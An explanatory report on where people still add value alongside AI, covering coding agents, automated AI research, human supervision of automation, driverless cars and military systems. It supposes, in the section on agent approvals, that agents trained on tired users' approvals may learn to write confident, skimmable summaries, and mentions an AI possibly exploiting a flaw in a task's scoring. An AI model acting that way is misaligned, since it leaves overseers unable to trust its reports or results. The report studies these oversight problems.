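### Systems that act without a doctor

Most medical AI products support a doctor's decision instead of making it. A 2020 count that Agarwal and colleagues cite found 119 AI products for radiology, most of them support tools. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 46 of the 119.

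One exception outside radiology is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. Patients with a positive result then see an eye specialist, so the system replaces the doctor only for the first reading.

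## What do people still add to software, research and other long tasks?

In long tasks, people still choose the goal, supply facts that nobody wrote down, redirect the work when needed and judge the result. AI systems now do much of the rest, especially in software. Studies of long tasks rarely compare the human alone, the AI alone and the two combined, so they show where people are involved more clearly than how much people improve the result.

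A doctor reading a scan makes one decision, which a researcher can compare with a correct answer. Someone adding a payment page to a website makes hundreds of decisions, many of which depend on earlier ones. The request usually leaves out something that matters, such as the fact that one large customer still pays by an old method. An AI could write code that meets the request perfectly and still produce a page the company can't use.

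"AI alone" has a looser meaning in long tasks, because a person has usually at least chosen the task. A person can also do harm at one step and be necessary at another. For example, an engineer may add mistakes by rewriting the AI's code line by line, but could save the project by mentioning the old payment method.

Small differences in accuracy at each step compound. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the AI gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The AI succeeds 36% of the time. A person who corrects half of its mistakes raises this to 61%. But if that person also spoils 3% of the steps the AI got right, the success rate falls to 13%. Mistakes usually do less damage in real tasks, because tests and later steps reveal many of them, but second-guessing every step is still much riskier than stepping in when something has gone wrong.

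### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. The agent took about ten actions for each instruction.

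Sessions went better when the person understood the problem. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, with success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices rescued it 4% of the time and experts 15%.

Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to enforce. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had confirmed success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs, so a programming background made only a modest difference.

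In these comparisons, an AI model judged both the person's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made the person look more expert. The analysis also left out sessions that ran without a person, so it can't show how the agent would have done alone.

### From written code to finished software

Early trials of AI coding tools gave conflicting results on whether they helped. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of 4,867 developers at three companies and found that a code-suggestion tool increased completed tasks by 26%, though with large uncertainty (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%). In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI.

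*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, suggests why such results differ. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

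The average developer's output rose 109%, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably wasn't responsible for the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier months, and with colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed, their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level.

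Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing over months of use, so a short trial would have missed most of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been due to chance. The developers in METR's study worked on mature projects, which fits this pattern.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the company's developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But a pull request is only a step towards software that somebody uses.

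In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured the later steps. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

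| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort that has to follow it. If both inputs matter equally, an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of a stage is

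output = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what the previous stage delivers and L is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling X raises output by 21%, tripling it raises output by 24%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. More people, or tools that take over the later stage, would do more for output than still more code.

The number of releases may understate the gain, because a team can put more into each one. So the researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

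Anthropic has reported a much larger increase in code than He and colleagues found. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, which the company also thinks is somewhat high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase in code implies that a researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

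All these studies compare people using AI with people working without it. They can show whether AI augmented people's work, which it did not in METR's trial, but they can't show whether the developers improved on what an agent would have produced alone.

### When review takes most of the time

Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and one hour to review, so review is 11% of the total time. If an AI writes the change in six minutes, the total falls to 1.1 hours, about an eighth of what it was, and review becomes 91% of it. Dropping the review would then make the work another 11 times faster.

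This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that hasn't been sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If the review still takes an hour, even instant drafting could make the work only nine times faster than it was at the start.

The pressure on reviewers grows when the AI doesn't wait for them. An agent that needs six minutes per change can produce 80 in an eight-hour day, while one reviewer can check eight, so the backlog grows by 72 changes a day. The team can slow the agent down, find more reviewers, spend less time on each review or let some changes through unreviewed.

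The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer's load doubled. Pull requests the company labelled AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than similar-sized ones by the same developer in the same month.

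The company kept up mainly by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an automated AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests had also tripled, so roughly nine times as many had no human review.

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. Some silent approvals may reflect approval fatigue, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

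Human review has declined less uniformly in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific AI users may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had written with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

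### What a skipped review can miss

Whether to drop review depends on what the reviewers catch. Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI-written changes contain a serious fault, that reviewers find half of them, and that reviewing all 100 changes takes 100 hours. Reviewers then catch five faults, or one every 20 hours. Review therefore saves time if a fault that reaches customers would take more than 20 hours to fix. A misplaced button may take less time than that, but a leak of customers' card numbers would take far more.

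He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality as human review declined. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures count only faults that somebody noticed and corrected soon afterwards. They miss undiscovered security holes, failures once the software is in use, and code that will be hard to maintain. When fewer people read the code, fewer can notice its faults. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, which these measures don't capture.

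Automated review can do some of the work of human reviewers. Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on past changes to its own code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website. Its engineers had missed those bugs. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the AI reviewer would have raised.

A second AI may make the same mistakes as the first. In the AI-safety experiment by Shi and colleagues, the errors of human committees and AI models had a correlation of 0.41, while the errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of 0.60. If the right answer had been chosen whenever either source had it, a model paired with people would have reached 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 75% for the two models together. The tasks were questions with known answers, not code review, but the results suggest that a human reviewer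 can still notice things a second model overlooks.

A company can have people review only the riskiest changes, rather than all or none of them. In the example with 10 faults per 100 changes, suppose the riskiest 20 changes contain eight of the faults. By reviewing only those 20, people catch four faults instead of five and save 80 hours, and the average change takes 18 minutes instead of 66.

That result depends on knowing which changes are risky. If the company picked the 20 at random, its reviewers would catch only one fault. The Google DeepMind fact-checker identified its own weak answers well enough for this kind of division to work. But when Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, choosing between the human's answer and the model's did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the better of the two, even with the best rule for each combination.

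### Research at the AI companies

AI research combines engineering, such as writing code and running experiments, with decisions about which questions to ask and which results to believe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to release a system.

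OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its researchers' tasks turned out. Over a recent six-month period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

These interventions don't prove that the agents needed help. A researcher may have stepped in out of impatience or because they had changed their mind about what they wanted. Some of the tasks might have succeeded anyway, and some interventions may have slowed the work. OpenAI could test whether the interventions helped by leaving the agents alone in a random sample of these cases.

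Anthropic published a different measure in September 2026. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement), and means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborates with people or leads in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached level 5.

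The 26% is therefore closer to human-on-the-loop work than to work without people. It also doesn't show that this work is human-optional, because the index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how good the result would be without supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated itself using internal records such as Slack messages. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

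### An independent test of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had written and submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model's data have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and access to the internet and powerful computers. They couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them.

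The researchers fixed one software bug, and the agents did all the other engineering. The agents reviewed earlier work, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but they dropped the promising ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

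The agents' response to criticism suggests what a person might add. Their own AI reviewer didn't recommend acceptance in any of about 15 rounds of revision, and it identified many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised. But it listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded to them all by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A researcher might have rescued the projects with a few minutes' work by telling the agents which objection mattered and when to start again.

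Kirgis and colleagues compared the agents' papers with the standard the human authors were aiming for. They didn't test researchers working with agents. The experiment also covered only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work and had their own preferred way of answering the question. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model. The researchers plan to test newer models on more papers.

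### Where AI beats experts

Agents do much better at research when a computer can score every attempt. Anthropic has tested how much its models can speed up a small AI training program. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster.

In another project, agents studied whether a weaker AI can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the researchers worked. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

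| Task | People alone | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a training program | 4 times faster | 52 times faster | Not reported |
| Supervising a stronger AI | 23% | 97% | Not reported |
| Two open-ended research questions | Submitted to NeurIPS | Both papers rejected by the original authors | Not tested |

The missing column limits what these comparisons can show. However large the AI's lead over an expert, the expert's help might improve its results, or it might slow the AI down or steer it away from a good idea. A researcher who could never find a 52-fold speed-up might still notice if the AI had achieved one by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Similarly, the rejected papers don't show that a human researcher would have gained by using the agent.

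The two kinds of research also suggest different future roles for people. Anthropic argues that great insights are rare and that most progress in AI comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. If so, people could spend nearly all their time setting directions while agents did the rest, and research would speed up even if the agents never developed good judgement. The work of Kirgis and colleagues suggests a difficulty with this argument, because somebody has to recognise when an approach has failed, and that decision comes up throughout a project, not only at the start.

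AI may also be getting better at such decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. But Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so the test doesn't show how often the model would have replaced a good decision with a worse one.

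## Can a person who only supervises catch the system's mistakes?

A person who only supervises an automated system catches some of its mistakes, but supervising can be harder than doing the work. The supervisor has to stay alert for rare mistakes and then take over quickly, perhaps without much recent practice. If the system is very accurate, the supervisor's wrong interventions can outnumber the mistakes they catch.

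This problem long predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial plants where computers had taken over processes that people used to control by hand. Designers automated what they could and left an operator to watch the computer and step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement takes away the practice operators need and leaves them the hardest situations to handle.

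Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, while someone out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy handling. Taking over also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people learn by running it. Former manual operators supervised many automated plants at the time, and Bainbridge noted a concern that their successors would lack this knowledge.

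An operator also needs to know what is happening when taking over, knowledge that researchers now call situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

### Lapses of attention and automation bias

Even a supervisor who could take over perfectly would first have to notice the problem. Bainbridge cites vigilance research, including Mackworth's 1950 work, as evidence that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

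Supervisors can also accept a mistake that is right in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output because a system produced it, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In the AI-safety experiment by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw an AI's suggestions corrected fewer of its errors. On one set of factual questions, committees of raters were 26.3 percentage points less accurate when they could see an AI's candidate answers. That AI couldn't search the web, so the raters may have relied on a poorly informed assistant. On questions about fairness, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with the same kind of help. These comparisons were observational, but they suggest that people don't adjust their trust enough to how good the AI is at each task.

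### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, and its supervisor catches half of its mistakes but wrongly overrides 1% of its right answers. In every 1,000 cases, the supervisor corrects 0.5 mistakes on average and introduces about 10, so only about one in 21 interventions is correct. A supervisor who catches half of the mistakes could override no more than about one right answer in 2,000 without introducing more mistakes than they correct.

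The supervisor may still be worth having if a missed mistake does more than 20 times as much harm as a wrong override. Braking for a harmless shadow usually delays a driver by a few seconds, while failing to brake for a child may kill someone. But wrong overrides can also be dangerous, for example if the car behind is too close.

When mistakes are rare, supervisors also get little practice at recognising them. A supervisor who checks 50 cases a day would come across one mistake about every 20 working days, and would miss half of them. As the system improves, the supervisor gets even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

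### Do people lose skill by working with AI?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. After the tool was introduced, the date of each examination determined whether it was switched on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

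Before they had the AI tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors examining mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes during the same period.

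The clinics' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. They could take more patients from their waiting lists because Poland had suspended its screening programme. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the busier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have helped test these explanations.

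The patients differed too, but the fall in detection rates remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It was largest at the two clinics that started with the highest rates. Those clinics may have had an unusually good first period and then returned to normal.

A later Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

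| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill. It had no control group, and its estimate is imprecise enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%. The two studies therefore don't clearly contradict each other.

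AI might help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, although the study covered only six doctors.

If working with AI weakens people's unaided work, a trial that compares work with and without AI during the same period will overstate the benefit. The Polish doctors detected adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI tool arrived. In the second period, they detected adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI seems to have helped when only those two rates are compared.

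### Cars that a driver must watch

In a car with Level 2 automation, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. This is the job Bainbridge described, but the driver has seconds to act instead of minutes. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 500 feet in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to work out what is happening.

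Crash reports don't show whether driving is safer when a person supervises the system. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most US crash reports for Level 2 cars involve Teslas, but says this reflects the number of Teslas on the road more than a higher risk per mile. A useful comparison would need the miles people drove with the system on and similar miles driven without it.

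*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that in San Francisco, automated test cars with a human safety driver had about as many crashes per million miles as cars driven by people. The automated systems might have crashed more often without the safety drivers, so this result doesn't show that the drivers were useless.

Insurance claims allow a rough comparison between drivers with modern assistance and cars without drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven cars, which have driver assistance. Those figures imply that the newest human-driven cars had roughly 20%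 fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, a much smaller reduction than Waymo's.

This comparison suggests that a driverless car can be much safer than a person with driver assistance, but it doesn't show that supervision itself causes crashes. Waymo uses different technology from an ordinary car, and many of the assisted drivers were probably steering for themselves, with only features such as automatic emergency braking.

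### How safe are driverless cars?

The strongest published evidence also comes from Waymo. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the peer-reviewed study's main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

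In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues put the human benchmark at 2.80 injury crashes per million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the study found a rate 80% lower for Waymo, which would be about one injury crash every 1.8 million miles. A person who supervised such a car for 10,000 miles a year would wait about 180 years, on average, for an injury crash. They would see smaller errors more often, but people are still bad at this kind of watching.

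Alvarez (2026) reports newer figures from Waymo in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*. Waymo claims that by March 2026 its cars had been in 45 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Together, the 94% and the 45 imply about three such crashes, compared with about 48 for human drivers. By June, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles.

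The comparison is fair in counting Waymo's crashes regardless of fault and in matching the human benchmark to the areas where Waymo operates. But Waymo's own researchers produced the peer-reviewed studies. An unsigned article by Mentat notes that Waymo also built the human benchmark, and that an update covering 170 million miles had not yet been peer-reviewed. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

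Mentat also notes that the benchmark adds 32% to cover crashes that people never report. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over the 220 million miles. Without the addition, that figure would be about 76%, so the adjustment can't explain the whole gap.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker because fatal crashes are rare. US drivers have between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles, so they would have had only three or four over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. The results also come from one company in selected cities, so they don't show that another company's cars are safe.

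Driverless services still employ remote staff, who can answer a question from a stuck car, such as whether it may drive around a delivery van blocking its lane. This differs from remote driving, and Kusano and colleagues describe Waymo's service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Because the car requests help, nobody has to watch miles of uneventful driving to notice a problem, but this works only if the car detects that it needs help. The crash rates describe the whole service, including any remote help, so they don't measure the AI alone.

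### When AI agents ask for approval

An AI agent can give its supervisor far more to follow than a car does. It may write plans, run commands and exchange messages with other programs faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that several connected problems with current agents weaken the abilities their overseers need.

The user has to do their own job while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. The agent repeatedly asks for permission, and approval fatigue sets in because most requests are harmless. If 199 out of 200 are safe, someone who clicks "approve" without reading will be right 199 times and save a lot of effort. Users also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they may become less able to recognise a bad request.

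Developers can make this worse if they treat approvals as evidence of good work. An agent trained to win approval from tired users may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Their position paper includes no new experiment, and part of its evidence comes from users' own accounts.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to rely on adapting.

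### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses that make people think. A user might record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent could also stop before an action with serious consequences, but group minor actions for a single review. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. They could also stop rewarding overseers for how much they approve.

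Researchers have tested some kinds of deliberate pause, but Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce their overreliance on AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's opinion scored no higher than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

The colonoscopy study is an accidental test of whether rotation and unaided practice protect skill. After they started using AI, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. Either that much practice didn't protect their skill, or something other than the AI caused the fall. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial showing that rotation, breaks or unaided practice makes people better at overseeing agents, and they call for more research on such remedies.

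Bainbridge made similar suggestions for plant operators, such as having them control the plant manually for a short period in every shift or practice on a simulator. She thought some failures happened too fast for a person to respond, and for those she recommended a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she recommended not building the plant.

The two papers differ on planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's work to check whether the overseer notices them. If errors occur naturally once in every 1,000 cases, an employer would need about 100,000 cases to see how someone handles 100 errors. Planting one error in every 100 cases would reduce this to about 10,000. But Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop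 trusting it. Telling overseers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one afterwards, might avoid this problem, but neither paper tests the idea.

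## When does human involvement help or hurt in military operations?

Human involvement helps most in military operations when people have time to check a target against information that the system lacks. Officers planning a strike on a building usually have hours or days to do this. Human involvement hurts when waiting for approval gives an incoming weapon time to arrive, and a missile-defence crew may have less than a minute to decide. Relying on an operator to steer a weapon also hurts when the radio link fails, as it may in the last seconds of an attack drone's flight.

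The evidence is weaker than in medicine or driving because armed forces keep most of their data secret and many published arguments are opinion pieces. Performance also has at least two measures, whether an attack achieves its military purpose and how many civilians or friendly troops it harms, and human involvement can improve one while worsening the other.

### Missile defence

A short-range ballistic missile travels about a mile per second near the end of its flight. If a radar picks it up 60 miles away, the defenders have less than a minute to identify it and fire, because their interceptor also needs time to reach it.

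The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it tracks and classifies a target but waits for an operator to order the launch, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it, so the human is only on the loop.

Cheap drones are hard to defend against more because of their number than their speed. If 60 attack drones approach a city within ten minutes, an operator who has to approve every shot has ten seconds for each. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that can destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. It argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more civilian and military deaths. The piece gives no casualty figures, but its reasoning is plausible where only drones are flying, because a wrong shot wastes an interceptor.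 A wrong shot can kill people if airliners or friendly aircraft are also in the area.

Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile designed to home in on radars. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and fired because they believed they were under attack. Their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms. A person approved the launch, based only on information from the system.

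On 2 April, the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to ready its launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further order.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. Trusting it suits a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who knew which aircraft were due back might prevent some of those mistakes, but not if they accepted every alarm.

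People can also misread a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) notes that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. More trust in the computer might have saved the airliner, the opposite of what might have saved the Tornado.

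### Attack drones and jamming

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by watching video from its camera. Hills and enemy jamming can cut the signal, often as the drone descends towards its target. With automatic final guidance, the pilot chooses a target while the signal still works, and an onboard computer then steers the drone the rest of the way by tracking the target's image.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, published the best-known estimate of the effect in 2025. She reported that automatic guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, one hit takes five to ten manually steered drones but only one or two guided ones. The Cipher Brief puts the price of the cheapest drones at $400. At that price, each hit costs $2,000–$4,000 with manual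 steering and about $500–$570 with automatic guidance, excluding the guidance equipment.

These are broad estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Pilots may save guided drones for targets that are easy to follow, and jamming varies from place to place. Hit rates also don't measure the risk that a civilian walks up to the vehicle after the link is lost, when the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

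Finding a target automatically is harder than following one that a pilot has chosen. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His figure comes from experience rather than a published test. Together, the two estimates suggest that a drone pilot adds more by choosing the target than by steering the last few hundred yards.

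### Does the side that waits for approval lose?

A second opinion piece in The Cipher Brief sets out the argument for removing people from some decisions. AI can gather information and suggest an action almost instantly, but the whole process runs at human speed as long as a person has to decide. If an enemy lets its machines decide, it can act many times while the other side acts once, so human review may be a disadvantage as well as a safeguard.

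The piece argues mainly from computer security. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who takes weeks to approve a fix will often be too late.

But much of that delay may come from waiting for a reviewer. If attackers need a day, an hour-long review that starts immediately uses about 4% of the available time, while leaving a repair in a queue over the weekend uses all of it. More reviewers, or a rule that urgent repairs go first, could remove most of the delay while keeping human review.

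The argument therefore depends on what limits each decision:

| Decision | Typical time available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | Under a minute | Human reaction time |
| Steering a drone through jamming | Seconds | The radio link |
| Repairing an exposed software flaw | A day or less | Often the queue for review |
| Attacking a moving vehicle | Minutes | Human reaction time, in some cases |
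| Attacking a known building | Days or longer | The quality of the information |
| Boarding a suspect ship | Hours or days | The quality of the information |

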